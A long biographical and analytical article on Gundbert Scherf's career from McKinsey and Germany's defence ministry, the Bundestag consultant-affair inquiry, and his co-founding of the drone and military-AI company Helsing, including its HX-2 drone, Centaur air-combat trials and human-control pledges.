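# Gundbert Scherf's path from Germany's defence ministry to co-founding Helsing

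## From McKinsey to the defence ministry, 2014 to 2016

Gundbert Scherf is a German businessman and former defence official who co-founded Helsing in 2021 and is its co-chief executive. The Munich company makes strike drones and artificial intelligence software for armed forces. Helsing's customers include the German armed forces and Ukraine, according to Unternehmertag, a German business conference that invited Scherf to speak. Scherf came from the consultancy McKinsey, where he worked before and after holding a senior armaments post at Germany's defence ministry.

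### How Germany buys weapons

Germany's Federal Ministry of Defence (BMVg) directs the Bundeswehr, the country's armed forces, from offices in Berlin and Bonn. In the mid-2010s it had nine departments and a planned strength of 2,000 posts, according to *Das Bundesministerium der Verteidigung stellt sich vor*, a ministry brochure with the organisation chart of December 2015. Two parliamentary state secretaries represented the minister in the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Two career-level state secretaries ran departments on her behalf, and "state secretary" alone usually means an official of this rank.

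The ministry steers armaments policy, and a subordinate agency, the procurement office in Koblenz (BAAINBw), does the buying. The office handles equipment from early research through contracts and use to scrapping, according to the ministry's April 2017 review of its armaments work, *5. Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung zu Rüstungsangelegenheiten*. The inspector general, the highest-ranking soldier, chooses between competing solutions to a military need.

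Parliament oversees all this in two ways. The constitution requires the Bundestag to set up a defence committee, according to the Bundestag's *The Defence Committee Tasks and Procedures*. The ministry also submits procurement and development contracts worth more than 25 million euros to parliament. There were about fifteen of these "25-million-euro submissions" a year, according to *Umfassende Bestandsaufnahme und Risikoanalyse zentraler Rüstungsprojekte* (2014), a review of major weapons projects by the outside consultants KPMG, P3 Group and TaylorWessing. The practice was based on decades of custom rather than a written rule, and the threshold had not changed in that time.

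### The 2014 review

Ursula von der Leyen, who became defence minister in December 2013, inherited a procurement system with a poor record. According to *Dialog zu Themen der Agenda Rüstung* (2015), a report by the ministry (BMVg) and the German defence industry's association (BDSV), large projects had often cost more and taken longer than planned, and then met the military's requirements only in part. In response, von der Leyen ordered an outside review. On 27 June 2014 the procurement office hired a consortium that did not include McKinsey. It consisted of the accountancy firm KPMG and the engineering consultancy P3, with the law firm TaylorWessing as a subcontractor.

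The consultants had three months to examine nine projects together worth more than 50 billion euros. They worked through tens of thousands of pages of files and held more than 100 interviews, mostly with officials. They identified about 140 problems and risks and made about 180 recommendations, which they expected would take considerable staff at least two years to carry out.

Their account of the Puma, an infantry fighting vehicle, illustrates what had gone wrong. The ministry began the project in 2002. It wanted a vehicle that could fight alongside main battle tanks, operate almost anywhere from polar regions to hot deserts, and fit into the future A400M transport aircraft. It allowed 30 months for a prototype and expected to have the whole series by 2014. The weight limit for air transport, 31.45 tonnes, forced repeated design changes, and a 30mm gun replaced the planned 50mm one. Even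 so, a platoon of four Pumas would need six aircraft, because crews have to remove the side armour before loading. In 2007 the ministry ordered series production before development was finished. By September 2014 it had received 13 test vehicles. The planned purchase had shrunk from 1,152 vehicles to 350, and the start of service was running six years late.

KPMG, P3 Group and TaylorWessing found similar problems across the portfolio. Budgets assumed the best case and held no adequate reserve for risks. Project leaders had little authority over the staff they needed from other departments, and often noticed risks only after they had caused delays or overruns. For some purchases, very few companies could do the work, which weakened the state's negotiating position. The consultants examined only the government's side and neither questioned nor assessed the arms manufacturers, so the review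 is a poor guide to how much of the delay was the industry's fault.

### Suder's appointment and Scherf's post

While the consultants were at work, von der Leyen brought in Katrin Suder from McKinsey, who became state secretary in charge of armaments on 1 August 2014. Suder had headed McKinsey's Berlin office since 2007 and coordinated its business with public authorities since 2009, according to *McKinsey's Client Projects*, an article on the website German Foreign Policy. The article says her main task was to break up the cosy relations between the military and the arms industry, which many blamed for the delays and rising costs.

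Scherf followed a month later. Suder brought him in from McKinsey, where the two had been colleagues for years, according to *Kurzbericht über meine persönlichen Erkenntnisse aus dem Untersuchungsausschuss zur Berateraffäre* (Keul, 2020), a Green Bundestag member's personal account of the parliamentary inquiry into the ministry's consultants. By then the review of the procurement system was almost finished. The consultants delivered it on 6 October 2014, so Scherf contributed little or nothing to its findings and worked instead on fixing the problems it identified.

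Scherf's post was *Beauftragter für die strategische Steuerung nationaler und internationaler Rüstungsaktivitäten der Bundeswehr*, or commissioner for the strategic steering of the Bundeswehr's national and international armaments activities ("armaments commissioner" below). The December 2015 chart shows his name outside the nine departments, and in the accompanying text the BMVg assigned the post directly to Suder. It gave the commissioner three duties: provide strategic impetus for armaments, steer the continuing improvement of the procurement system, and steer risk management for the central weapons projects.

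The most exact description of the commissioner's power is in the 2014 review, which was written with the post already in mind. Under its proposal, the leaders of roughly 100 larger projects, and of some especially risky ones, would write a status report every six months. Department heads could comment on a report but could not delay it. The commissioner would then act as a "filter", judging whether the risks to cost, performance, Germany's standing in its alliances or the ministry's reputation were serious enough to send the report to a new steering group under the state secretary. That group would also choose what to tell parliament.

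This was a plan, so it is weaker evidence of what Scherf did day to day. But by March 2015 the ministry had set up something close to it, an "armaments board". The second chapter of the ministry's first published armaments report, BMVg (2015), covered the projects before that board.

On paper, the inspector general selected weapons and the office in Koblenz signed arms contracts, while the commissioner did neither. Scherf's influence came from his access to Suder and, if the ministry followed the consultants' design, from a say over which troubled projects she would discuss. He did deal with some contracts, since Keul accuses him of awarding work at public events without tender, a matter included in the later inquiry.

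### What can be traced to Scherf

Scherf worked on the Armaments Agenda (*Agenda Rüstung*), a reform the ministry began in autumn 2014. It took up the consultants' recommendations and added subjects they had not covered, such as IT projects and public-private partnerships. One part set the direction of armaments policy, meaning what Germany should buy and which industries it should keep. Another dealt with how to manage purchases, and a third with the data and organisation that managers would need to stay in control. Suder was responsible for the whole programme. Judging by his job description, which included steering the improvement of procurement, Scherf was close to the centre of it, but hundreds of officials in Berlin, Bonn and Koblenz did the work.

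Scherf's role in the dialogue with industry is better documented. Von der Leyen started the dialogue in November 2014 and put Suder in charge, and BMVg and BDSV name Scherf, as commissioner, as the person who led it. From January 2015, experts from both sides met in four working groups on managing procurement, contracts, keeping equipment ready for use, and innovation. Heads of ministry departments and members of the association's board chaired the groups jointly, so it is hard to credit Scherf with any particular recommendation.

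Several of the results, published in June 2015, seem to address problems with the Puma. The participants proposed freezing the requirements when the inspector general chose a solution, the scope of work when the parties signed the contract, and the design before series production. They also proposed that contracts above 25 million euros contain rules for handling risks and changes, with regular meetings and a set procedure for escalating disputes. Other recommendations suited the industry, including fixing armaments investment at 20 per cent of the defence budget and reserving a tenth of the budget's investment spending for research and technology. The two sides did not agree on some questions of intellectual property, European procurement law and government support for arms exports.

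Scherf also stood in for Suder for a time while she was on leave after having a child, according to Wikiwand's *Katrin Suder*, a copy of the Wikipedia article about her. If so, an adviser with no department of his own acted for the official in charge of all German armaments. This would be the strongest sign of his standing in the ministry, but the claim needs a better source.

According to biographies of Scherf, he also helped build the Bundeswehr's cyber command and the ministry's digital directorate. The ministry began to reorganise this field while he was there and opened a new department for cyber and information technology in October 2016. The Bundeswehr's separate cyber branch followed in April 2017, after he had left. One link to Scherf is that the innovation group in his industry dialogue had called in 2015 for a body to coordinate cyber matters and for the pooling of resources. But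 the sources connect other people more directly with the new structures. Suder was in charge of cyber and IT, and Keul names Mühleck, an IT specialist whom Suder had recruited, as head of the new department. Scherf may well have contributed, but a biography alone is not enough evidence that he built these bodies.

### Did the reform work?

In April 2017 the ministry wrote that the Armaments Agenda was working ("Die Agenda Rüstung wirkt"). It listed a uniform system of risk management, a new overview of all projects and their connections, modernised contract management, several hundred additional posts approved for the procurement office, and half-yearly reports to parliament. By the end of 2016, about when Scherf left, officials had moved the results of the agenda's armaments management project into the regular organisation.

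Most of these are changes in how the ministry worked. The figures at the front of the ministry's review do not show whether weapons arrived sooner or cost less. The main figure is the 47 submissions, each for more than 25 million euros, that the ministry made to parliament between 2014 and March 2017, with a total value of about 15.87 billion euros. That is between fourteen and fifteen submissions a year. In 2014 the consultants had given the normal rate as fifteen. By this measure, the ministry submitted large contracts to parliament at about the same pace under the reformed system as under the old one.

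The ministry could point to individual successes, such as the Heron 1 surveillance drone for Mali. It signed the contract in July 2016, flights there began in November, and the system reached full capability in February 2017. But the Bundeswehr had already flown the same drone in Afghanistan since 2010, with a company supplying the system, so the project needed little of the development work that had gone wrong with the Puma.

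In March 2016 von der Leyen announced a "turnaround" in equipment (*Trendwende Material*), meant to give units what their tasks required after years of shortage. A year later the ministry expected that fully equipping the troops would take until the end of the following decade. Opposition politicians were more critical. In a motion recorded in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verteidigungsausschusses* (2019), the liberal FDP pointed to continuing difficulties in supplying the Bundeswehr with suitable equipment and used the ministry's own armaments reports to argue that projects were often clearly late.

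Hans-Peter Bartels, the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, whose office monitors soldiers' conditions for the Bundestag, was blunter still. He wrote that the turnaround had brought no noticeable improvement and that much of the equipment units did have was out of action for lack of spare parts or repair capacity. The political scientist Sebaldt (2020) finds that Bartels's membership of the Social Democrats and his role as the soldiers' advocate do not fully explain this criticism. Bartels was relying partly on the ministry's statement to the defence committee that units would go on managing shortages for longer than planned, and Sebaldt sees in this a clear divergence within the ministry's own position.

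It would be unfair to blame Scherf for all of this. Spare parts and repair capacity depend on budgets and decisions from long before 2014, and the largest projects run for well over a decade, so two years is too short to fix one that is in trouble. For the same reasons, it is difficult to give him much credit for equipment that arrived on time. The evidence indicates that he helped run a reform that changed procedures, and that the people who depended on the equipment were slow to see any benefit.

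### Dates and employment status

Keul gives Scherf's term as September 2014 to December 2016, after which he went back to McKinsey, "now as a partner". Warsaw Security Forum's *Gundbert Scherf* lists him as "Special Representative" at the ministry from 2014 to 2016. It also lists a McKinsey partnership, with responsibility for aerospace and defence and for part of the technology sector, but dates it only to the time before he founded Helsing. *McKinsey's Client Projects* puts his return in early 2017, with clients in aerospace and security. These dates are consistent if he left the ministry in December and started at McKinsey in the new year. Keul wrongly has Suder out of office by 2017, when Suder resigned in April 2018, but the other sources agree with her dates for Scherf to within a few weeks.

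Without Scherf's contract with the ministry or his agreement with McKinsey, it cannot be established whether he resigned from the firm or was seconded. According to some accounts, McKinsey seconded him, which would mean that he remained its employee, or at least kept a right to return, while he was steering reforms that affected companies McKinsey might advise. If he resigned, he had only the prospect of being hired again. His quick return to McKinsey is consistent with either, and so is his place on the ministry's organisation chart, because a ministry can give a post to someone on leave from a private employer. Keul's wording, that Suder "brought" him into the ministry, is also consistent with either.

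## The parliamentary inquiry into the ministry's consultants

Scherf had been back at McKinsey for about two years when the Bundestag opened an inquiry into how the defence ministry had hired outside consultants under von der Leyen. Germans call the controversy the "consultant affair" (*Berateraffäre*). It mostly concerned other people, above all Suder, but some of the events took place while Scherf was armaments commissioner, and one committee member accused him of repeatedly giving work to a business acquaintance of Suder's without a tender.

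### What set it off

The affair began in August 2018 after criticism from the federal audit office (Bundesrechnungshof), according to DW's *Bundestag to probe defense minister over contracts*. In a sample of 56 cases, the auditors reported breaches of procurement law and questioned whether the ministry needed the advice and whether it was worth the price. Keul writes that they also feared the ministry was becoming dependent on outsiders. Some contracts ran to several million euros, according to the Munich newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung.

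One of the auditors' complaints was that the ministry had improperly hired consultants under a framework contract for IT services. Such a contract lets an authority order services on agreed terms without a new tender each time. TRT World reported that the ministry blamed poor documentation and a mistaken assessment by experts at the procurement office.

The ministry's total spending on consultants was hard to establish. German media reports cited by TRT World put the auditors' estimate at up to 108 million dollars, compared with the 2.34 million officially declared. Keul says the ministry had never systematically recorded its use of consultants and had to piece the figures together when members of parliament asked. She was one of the Greens who put written questions to the government that autumn. In its reply, *Inanspruchnahme externer Beratung und Unterstützung durch das Bundesministerium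 der Verteidigung* (2018), the government classified the lists of contracts and did not name every firm.

Von der Leyen said the need for outside advice on the ministry's projects was "undisputed" and that the ministry had introduced controls to avoid further mistakes.

### How the committee worked

Suder, who had left office by then, refused to answer the defence committee's questions. The committee could compel her to testify only if it became a committee of inquiry. It is the only Bundestag committee that can turn itself into one, and it must do so if a quarter of its members ask, according to the Bundestag's *Bilanz der Arbeit des Verteidigungsausschusses* (2021). The FDP, the Left and the Greens held 11 of the 36 seats, enough to force an inquiry against the wishes of the governing parties. The committee opened the inquiry on 30 January 2019.

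A nine-member subcommittee conducted the inquiry. Its task included establishing the personal and political responsibility of the ministry's leaders. It obtained more than 4,700 files and questioned 41 witnesses and one expert in 17 public sessions from 21 March 2019 to 13 February 2020. Most witnesses came from the ministry and its agencies, and others came from the audit office and private business.

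Some evidence was missing. The ministry wiped von der Leyen's official phone after the committee asked for it, although she said it had held nothing relevant. Björn Seibert, the former head of the ministry's executive staff, told the committee he could not remember anything, according to *McKinsey's Client Projects*.

The defence committee adopted the final report on 16 September 2020 as printed paper 19/22400. It runs to more than 700 pages. The full Bundestag debated it for half an hour in early November, according to *Unter guten Freunden* (Brandt, 2020), an article in the left-wing weekly Jungle World.

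### Accenture and McKinsey

The largest strand of the inquiry concerned software for managing the maintenance of major equipment over its lifetime ("product lifecycle management"). The ministry's planning department, under General Erhard Bühler, led the project. Accenture consultants took part from the earliest stages, including discussions of whether to introduce the software at all. Keul argues that this early role should have excluded Accenture from any later tender.

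The ministry held no tender. Its planning department proposed using an existing framework contract with another company, SVA, which would take on Accenture as a subcontractor. Officials at the procurement office testified that the ministry had told them which subcontractor to use and left them nothing to check. By then Accenture had already started work.

Bühler and Suder were both friends of Timo Noetzel, who represented Accenture. Bühler testified that he had always expected Accenture to get the work because it was the leading firm in the field, and that other departments were responsible for procurement law. Suder said that the ministry knew about her friendship with Noetzel, that she had stayed out of the award, and that the procurement office in Koblenz was responsible for it anyway. All three told the committee they had kept private and business matters separate. But according to Brandt's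 summary of the final report, Suder approved the arrangement with Accenture and regularly followed the project. If so, her claim to have stayed out can be true only of the formal award.

Accenture's business with the Bundeswehr grew from about 459,000 euros in 2014 to about 20 million in 2018, according to *McKinsey's Client Projects*. McKinsey's own direct contracts totalled only around 7.5 million euros from 2014 to 2018. The business magazine Capital reported in January 2020 that McKinsey and its subsidiaries had earned about the same amount again by subcontracting for IABG, a formerly state-owned arms company. If so, members of parliament looking only at direct contracts would have missed about half of McKinsey's earnings. Keul later demanded that the ministry record every subcontractor and approve each subcontract.

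In another case, BWI, the Bundeswehr's state-owned IT provider, awarded contracts worth millions to Orphoz, a McKinsey subsidiary, without a tender. BWI's managing director, Meister, was a long-standing acquaintance of Suder, who had proposed him for the job. Keul considers these contracts unlawful, though she thinks BWI wasted more money by hiring staff it did not need.

*McKinsey's Client Projects* attributes McKinsey's earnings to a new nepotism among consultants under Suder and Scherf. It claims that McKinsey took some of its money through IABG to avoid suspicions of corruption. It includes no reply from McKinsey and names no contract that Scherf gave the firm. Marischka, writing for the anti-militarist campaign group IMI, complains more generally that senior people from consultancies took leading posts in the ministry while such firms won lucrative contracts.

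The timing is a fair reason for suspicion, but the figures do not show what Scherf did. They run to 2018, and he left at the end of 2016. Without a breakdown by year, they do not show how much McKinsey earned while he was in office. Keul describes the decisions on the maintenance software as going through Bühler's department, Suder and the procurement office, and she gives Scherf no part in them.

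### The accusation against Scherf

Keul's accusation is about a much smaller matter, the hiring of a moderator for public events. She writes that Scherf, as armaments commissioner, several times gave this work to a man named Triebel or his firm, LEAD, by direct award, without a competitive tender. Triebel, who appeared before the committee as a witness, had known Suder for many years through her work at McKinsey.

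Keul does not say how many contracts there were, when they were awarded or how much they were worth. These details matter because German procurement law allows direct awards below certain values, and in some cases above them. Moderating a conference may not cost much, and if the fees were small, the awards may have been lawful, though a more careful official would still have let someone else choose the moderator.

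In her conclusions, Keul describes Scherf, Meister and Bühler as confidants of Suder who knew both her and the contractors well. She says they therefore should have had no part in choosing the contractors, but that they chose them anyway and pressured the awarding offices to bypass legally required tenders.

Keul's evidence for this is much stronger in some cases than in others. On Accenture, she cites procurement officials who said the ministry had settled everything in advance. She also describes how a ministry official named Reichert pushed for the law firm Hogan Lovells in a case about the army's repair workshops, which Suder wanted to privatise. Reichert stopped the selection process when another firm came out ahead, then hired Hogan Lovells by direct award. The ministry spent 40 million euros on advisers for the privatisation, which it later abandoned. Keul describes no comparable episode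 involving Scherf. Her list of the damage to public finances includes the maintenance software, the workshops and BWI, but not LEAD.

Keul also thought the criminal offence of misusing public funds was still a possibility, and recommended sending the witness transcripts to prosecutors. She did not name Scherf in this connection.

Keul's account deserves some weight because she sat on the committee. But it is the personal account of one opposition politician whose party had helped to force the inquiry, and she finished it in March 2020, six months before the committee adopted its report. It includes no reply from Scherf or testimony by him. Suder's defence does little to help him either, because she said she had left the awards to others, and if Keul is right, Scherf was one of them. Keul also holds Suder responsible, because her duty of oversight extended to the people she had brought into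 the ministry.

It is less clear what the committee as a whole concluded about Scherf. According to Brandt, the final report found that the ministry had often given contracts directly to firms with friendly connections to it. The LEAD awards would fit that description, but neither Brandt nor the Bundestag's own summary of the inquiry mentions LEAD or Scherf. Both texts are short, so the report may still discuss him, but the omission suggests that he was not among the people the committee chiefly blamed.

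### Who took the blame

Von der Leyen was the last witness. She defended the use of outside experts but conceded that rules on awarding contracts had been broken, according to AP's *EU chief von der Leyen testifies at German defense inquiry*.

The governing parties, the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats, cleared von der Leyen in June 2020. Their 75-page document found that she was not responsible for lucrative contracts being awarded without proper oversight, The Week's *Ursula von der Leyen* reported, citing Politico. They reasoned that, with one exception, she had signed hardly any of the decision papers herself, and that state secretaries had often made the decisions. This shifted responsibility to the state secretaries, Suder's level. Henning Otte, the CDU/CSU's defence spokesman, dismissed the inquiry as much ado about nothing.

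The Greens, the FDP and the Left wrote in a dissenting opinion attached to the final report that von der Leyen bore overall responsibility. They described a "system of organised irresponsibility" in which the ministry applied its internal controls only sporadically, and concluded that, for the most part, only the consultants had understood the maintenance software project. The far-right AfD moved to withdraw Suder's Bundeswehr Cross of Honour in gold, according to a Bundestag paper of March 2020.

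Neither von der Leyen nor her critics disputed that the ministry had broken procurement rules. They differed mainly over how far up the ministry the blame should go.

### Rules on conflicts of interest and changing sides

According to Keul, the ministry had no rule requiring officials to report personal acquaintance with contractors. Suder believed she had met every compliance requirement, since everyone knew where she had worked and who her friends were. Noetzel testified that Suder had told him she had formally reported their friendship. No other witness knew of such a report, and Keul concludes that there was none. Because the ministry had no reporting rule, Scherf would not have had to report any acquaintance with Triebel.

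General procurement law was stricter for large contracts. Since April 2016, Germany's procurement regulation (Vergabeverordnung) has barred officials from taking part in an award if they have a financial or personal interest in the outcome. It applies only to contracts above the European Union's thresholds, which a contract for moderating an event would be unlikely to reach.

When Scherf left McKinsey for the ministry in 2014, Germany had no cooling-off period, even for ministers. Many countries impose such a period, during which people leaving public office cannot take certain jobs or need approval for them. Germany introduced one in 2015 for ministers and parliamentary state secretaries, who must report any outside job they plan to take within 18 months of leaving. The government can forbid the job, normally for up to a year and in serious cases for the full 18 months. Scherf held neither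 office, so the rule did not apply when he returned to McKinsey.

An older rule in the Federal Civil Servants Act covers retired officials and former officials who draw a pension. For up to five years, they must report work that is connected with their former duties and could harm official interests, and the authority can prohibit it. The rule would not have applied to Scherf if he was on an ordinary employment contract, or if he was a civil servant who left after 28 months without a pension, so he was probably free to return to McKinsey at once.

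The same rules were in force in 2021, when he co-founded Helsing. Even a former minister would have been free to do so more than four years after leaving office. The five-year period for civil servants would have run until December 2021, so if that rule applied to him, he might have had to report the new company.

In her March 2020 account, Keul called for cooling-off periods for the ministry's leadership, similar to those for Bundeswehr officers, to stop direct moves between the ministry and its contractors. Such rules would have affected Scherf both when he joined the ministry and when he left. She also wanted a procedure for disclosing personal ties, and a contract-awarding office that did not take instructions from the ministry.

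The ministry's own changes mostly concerned purchasing. It centralised the supervision of its awarding offices in one unit with more staff, set up a central procurement office that also handles the ministry's requests for consultants, and issued two new regulations on hiring them. Since March 2024, Parliament has required lobbyists in the Bundestag's lobby register to declare public posts they held in the previous five years, but that period is too short to include Scherf's.

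Transparency International (2020) found that in many cases neither parliament nor the government exercised proper control over German defence policy and procurement, partly because the legal rules on conflicts of interest were hard to enforce. Members of parliament cited the auditors' worry about dependence again in a question about outside advisers, which the government answered in June 2026 (Bundesregierung, 2026).

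## The founding of Helsing and its stated views on military AI

Scherf founded Helsing in March 2021 with Torsten Reil, now the other co-chief executive, and Niklas Köhler, its president and chief product officer.

### The three founders

Reil studied biology and founded NaturalMotion, a games company spun out of Oxford University. The American developer Zynga bought it in 2014. Köhler, a machine learning engineer, had started a company called Hellsicht in 2017 to work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. Hellsicht became part of Helsing, which gave the new company AI expertise from the start.

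Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, an early investor in Helsing, called Scherf the company's key link to government, according to a 2024 article from the news site Sifted that BeBeez republished. She said that selling in Germany means winning over the military and then parliament, which takes someone who understands from the inside how both work. Much of Scherf's knowledge of them must come from his time at the ministry or from advising the defence industry at McKinsey.

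Reil has traced the idea for Helsing to Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. He told Wired in 2023 that he had become worried about open societies falling behind in key technologies. Scherf gave a similar reason in July 2025, at Helsing's first press day in Munich. According to Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe*, he said the founders already believed that Europe's democracies were under attack when they met in 2020. Both men were speaking after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had made such worries common, but they started the company eleven months before the invasion.

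### Investors and the Spotify protests

Helsing raised 100 million euros in its first large funding round in November 2021, led by Prima Materia, the investment firm of Daniel Ek, who founded the music service Spotify. The American firm General Catalyst led the next two rounds, of 209 million euros in September 2023 and 450 million in July 2024. Prima Materia led a 600 million euro round in June 2025, which valued Helsing at 12 billion euros. In July 2026 the company raised another 1.8 billion dollars at a valuation of 18 billion dollars, from investors including JPMorgan Chase.

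Scherf had to fight hard for investment before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to *Spy cockroaches and AI robots* (2025), a Reuters report published in The Star. Ek invested three months before the invasion, so Scherf probably struggled to find other investors.

Some musicians called for a boycott of Spotify in 2021, and more did so in 2025, because they did not want income from their music to support military technology. Ek, who also chairs Helsing, invested through Prima Materia, not Spotify. But Spotify made him rich, and the artists' objection does not depend on which of his companies made the investment.

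### From software to drones

Helsing began by writing software for other companies' weapons. It partnered with the German arms maker Rheinmetall in 2022 and the Swedish aircraft maker Saab in 2023. Its early contracts included an electronic warfare upgrade for the German Eurofighter, according to The Decoder. Electronic warfare means detecting, jamming and deceiving an enemy's radio and radar.

The war in Ukraine changed Helsing's business. The company first helped automate the analysis of satellite radar images there. Around the start of 2024 it began to look at making artillery more accurate, but its Ukrainian partners said they more urgently needed drones that could hit targets 40 to 100 kilometres away, beyond the reach of artillery, and keep working under heavy jamming.

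Helsing and a Ukrainian manufacturer, Terminal Autonomy, responded with the HF-1, a cheap drone with a plywood body. Terminal Autonomy supplied the hardware and Helsing the software. By July 2025 Ukraine had received 1,950 of the 4,000 ordered and had used several hundred, according to Helsing figures in Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*. Helsing had also announced its own drone, the HX-2, in December 2024.

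Scherf said at the press day that users had wanted the new capabilities faster than Helsing could fit them into older weapons. Helsing's experience with Rheinmetall partly supports him, because it shows that a company selling only software depends on manufacturers who may change their minds. The partnership fell through in 2024, and Rheinmetall turned to Helsing's competitor Auterion.

Helsing has since moved much further into hardware. It bought the aircraft maker Grob in 2025 and is developing an uncrewed combat jet, the CA-1 Europa. It also has an underwater glider that listens for submarines. In October 2026 it presented an air defence system with two interceptor missiles of its own, according to hartpunkt's *CONTRA, AD-1 Inferno und AD-2 Ambush* (2026).

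### What the AI in an HX-2 does

The HX-2 is a loitering munition, a drone carrying explosives that can wait over an area and then fly into its target. It weighs 12 kilograms, including up to four kilograms of payload. It has four electric propellers and a range of about 100 kilometres.

According to Calibre Defence, the drone uses AI for three tasks, the first of which is navigation. Russian forces jam satellite signals such as GPS, so a camera under the drone films the ground, and software works out the drone's position by comparing hundreds of terrain features with a stored digital map. Simon Brünjes, the Helsing manager responsible for the drone, likened this to a hiker finding two mountains on a map and working out where he must be standing.

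The software also detects objects and classifies them, for instance as military vehicles, using context as well as the camera image. This is called automatic target recognition. Once the drone has locked on to a target, the software tracks it through the last part of the flight, even if the radio link to the operator fails.

A related function finds a target again after the drone has lost sight of it by comparing appearance, position, time and direction of movement. Helsing puts its accuracy at 99.9 per cent, but the figure means little without the test conditions, because picking out one of two similar trucks on a smoky road is harder than finding a lone tank in a field.

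With Altra, another Helsing program, one operator can control a swarm of dozens of these drones. The operator's role is to approve the strike. According to Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, Brünjes said Ukraine would not use automatic target recognition at all, to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens.

### The Centaur trial

Helsing's most ambitious test of autonomy so far put Centaur, a program for air combat "beyond visual range", in a crewed fighter jet. In this kind of combat, pilots follow each other by radar and fire missiles from as far as 100 kilometres away. Helsing trains Centaur by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. Copies of the program fight one another in a simulator, and when one finds a better tactic, the next round starts from that tactic. According to Helsing, Centaur can gather a million flight hours in three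 days this way. Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025) reported from the press day that an experienced human pilot retires with about 5,000.

Saab and Helsing installed Centaur in a Gripen E and flew it three times over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Once the pilot switched it on, Centaur controlled the aircraft using data from the jet's own sensors, according to Helsing (2025). A safety pilot could take back control at any time. On the third flight, Centaur faced a real Gripen D. Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), which reproduces Saab's announcement, reports that the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and cut off command data to test how well Centaur performed without it.

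Ukrinform wrote that the AI made every decision about manoeuvring and engaging the target. But according to both of the companies' own announcements, Centaur flew the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire, so firing was still up to the pilot.

The results of the flights are classified. At the press day, Helsing let journalists watch a simulated battle between two jets controlled by Centaur and two experienced fighter pilots. After about ten minutes, the pilots had fired all six of their missiles without a hit. Helsing reported more simulated wins over human pilots in September 2026, for the CA-1 Europa, according to ntv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026). The flights are good evidence that Centaur can control a real fighter jet, but the evidence that it beats human pilots comes from simulation, which is also how it trained.

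The CA-1, which should first fly in 2027, will have no pilot on board to fire when Centaur recommends it. Anyone approving a shot will have to do so by radio, and the enemy will try to jam the link.

### Selling only to democracies

Wired reported in 2023 that Helsing had pledged to sell only to democratic governments. The company still puts this pledge at the centre of its ethics. *Dedication To Mission*, a page on its website, says Helsing has "quantitative and qualitative guidelines" for judging possible customer countries, and that many cases are easy while others need more context.

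The page does not publish the guidelines or name a country that failed them. It describes the ethics process as internal, though standardised and transparent, and gives no outsider a vote. So in practice Helsing's managers decide what counts as a democracy. German law also requires a government licence to export weapons, but the government's test is not whether the buyer is a democracy.

Ukraine shows why Helsing might want some discretion over which countries it supplies. Ukraine did not hold the presidential election due in 2024 because its law forbids elections under martial law. A rule based only on elections could have barred Helsing from supplying the country whose defence did most to shape the company. Most people would think Helsing is right to supply Ukraine, but the same discretion would let it make an exception for a less deserving customer with a large budget.

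The pledge is weaker once Helsing has delivered the weapons, because the company can refuse new orders from a country that stops being a democracy but cannot take back the drones it has already supplied. It might keep some control over them through software. Brünjes said that conditions on the Ukrainian front change about every two weeks and that Helsing keeps adapting its system to them, so drones cut off from updates would probably become less useful over time.

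But Helsing also promises its customers control, and it wants "sovereign democracies" to make the ethical decisions about its technology. Customers of Clarity, the battlefield intelligence platform it introduced in November 2026, control the platform's data and operations, according to EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets*. The more control customers have, the less Helsing can do if their politics change. This problem may have no good solution, because a European government would be unlikely to accept a supplier that could switch off its weapons.

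### Human control when the link fails

Helsing's other main promise is that a person decides on the use of force. When Helsing (2024) announced the HX-2, Scherf said it offered autonomy "while retaining full human control and oversight". Antoine Bordes, who leads the company's AI work, told engineering students that the decision to open fire "must remain in human hands", according to École Polytechnique.

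In an interview with Der Spiegel in February 2026, Scherf said that Helsing does not build "autonomous killer machines". Two English reports from osna.fm differ on what he said next. *Helsing Founder Demands Europe‑Only NATO Armaments for the Eastern Front* reports him as saying that no machine in Helsing's system makes any decision. *Helsing Founder Demands a Fully European Defense for NATO's Eastern Flank* reports him as saying that no machine makes a decision on its own. The first version would be hard to reconcile with Centaur, which chose its own manoeuvres.

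Human control is harder to maintain when jamming cuts the link to the drone. According to Resilience Media, Brünjes said at the press day that an HX-2 that loses contact aborts its attack and returns to the last point where it had a connection, where a person must decide again. But Ukrinform reported that the drone can continue without the link if the operator has already approved the strike and the drone has locked on. The two accounts are compatible if an HX-2 aborts only when it loses contact before approval.

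When jamming cuts the operator's link to the drone, human approval can mean approval in advance. At 220 kilometres an hour, a drone takes about a minute to cover the last four kilometres. A civilian car could stop beside the target in that time, and the operator could no longer call off the attack. Nobody can call back an artillery shell either, and a shell is usually less precise, but it does not search for its target again. If an HX-2 loses sight of the approved vehicle and its software picks out the wrong one, the drone will hit something no person approved.

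Janes went further in December 2024, taking Helsing's claim that the HX-2 is immune to jamming to mean that the drone could still search for, identify and engage targets without a link. Meta-Defense (2025) gave a similar account based on public documentation, in which an operator stays "in or on the loop". A person in the loop must approve each strike, while a person on the loop only supervises and can step in, which requires a working link.

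Brünjes confirmed that the drone could technically find and strike a target by itself. He said Helsing had chosen not to enable this for Ukraine because the fighting was on Ukrainian territory among Ukrainian civilians. He had seen targets near the front that were close to kindergartens.

Helsing keeps a human in the loop as a matter of policy, and that policy may change. Brünjes said a full-scale war with Russia or China would be "a different question", because a side that held back on moral grounds might lose to one that did not. This is a serious argument, and many officers would agree with it. Scherf wants NATO to buy the HX-2 for a war with Russia, so Helsing's promise is least certain in the war where its drones would matter most.

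Governments may also stop asking for a human in the loop. Calibre Defence noted that Western armed forces demand one. But *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026), a report for the investigative outlet Correctiv, found that the German government now considers it possible in principle to use weapons without human involvement and is pressing for more leeway internationally. Reil has said that Europe must be able to decide for itself what degree of autonomy it accepts, according to Resilience Media. If Germany accepted more autonomy, Helsing could follow without abandoning its view that democracies should make such choices.

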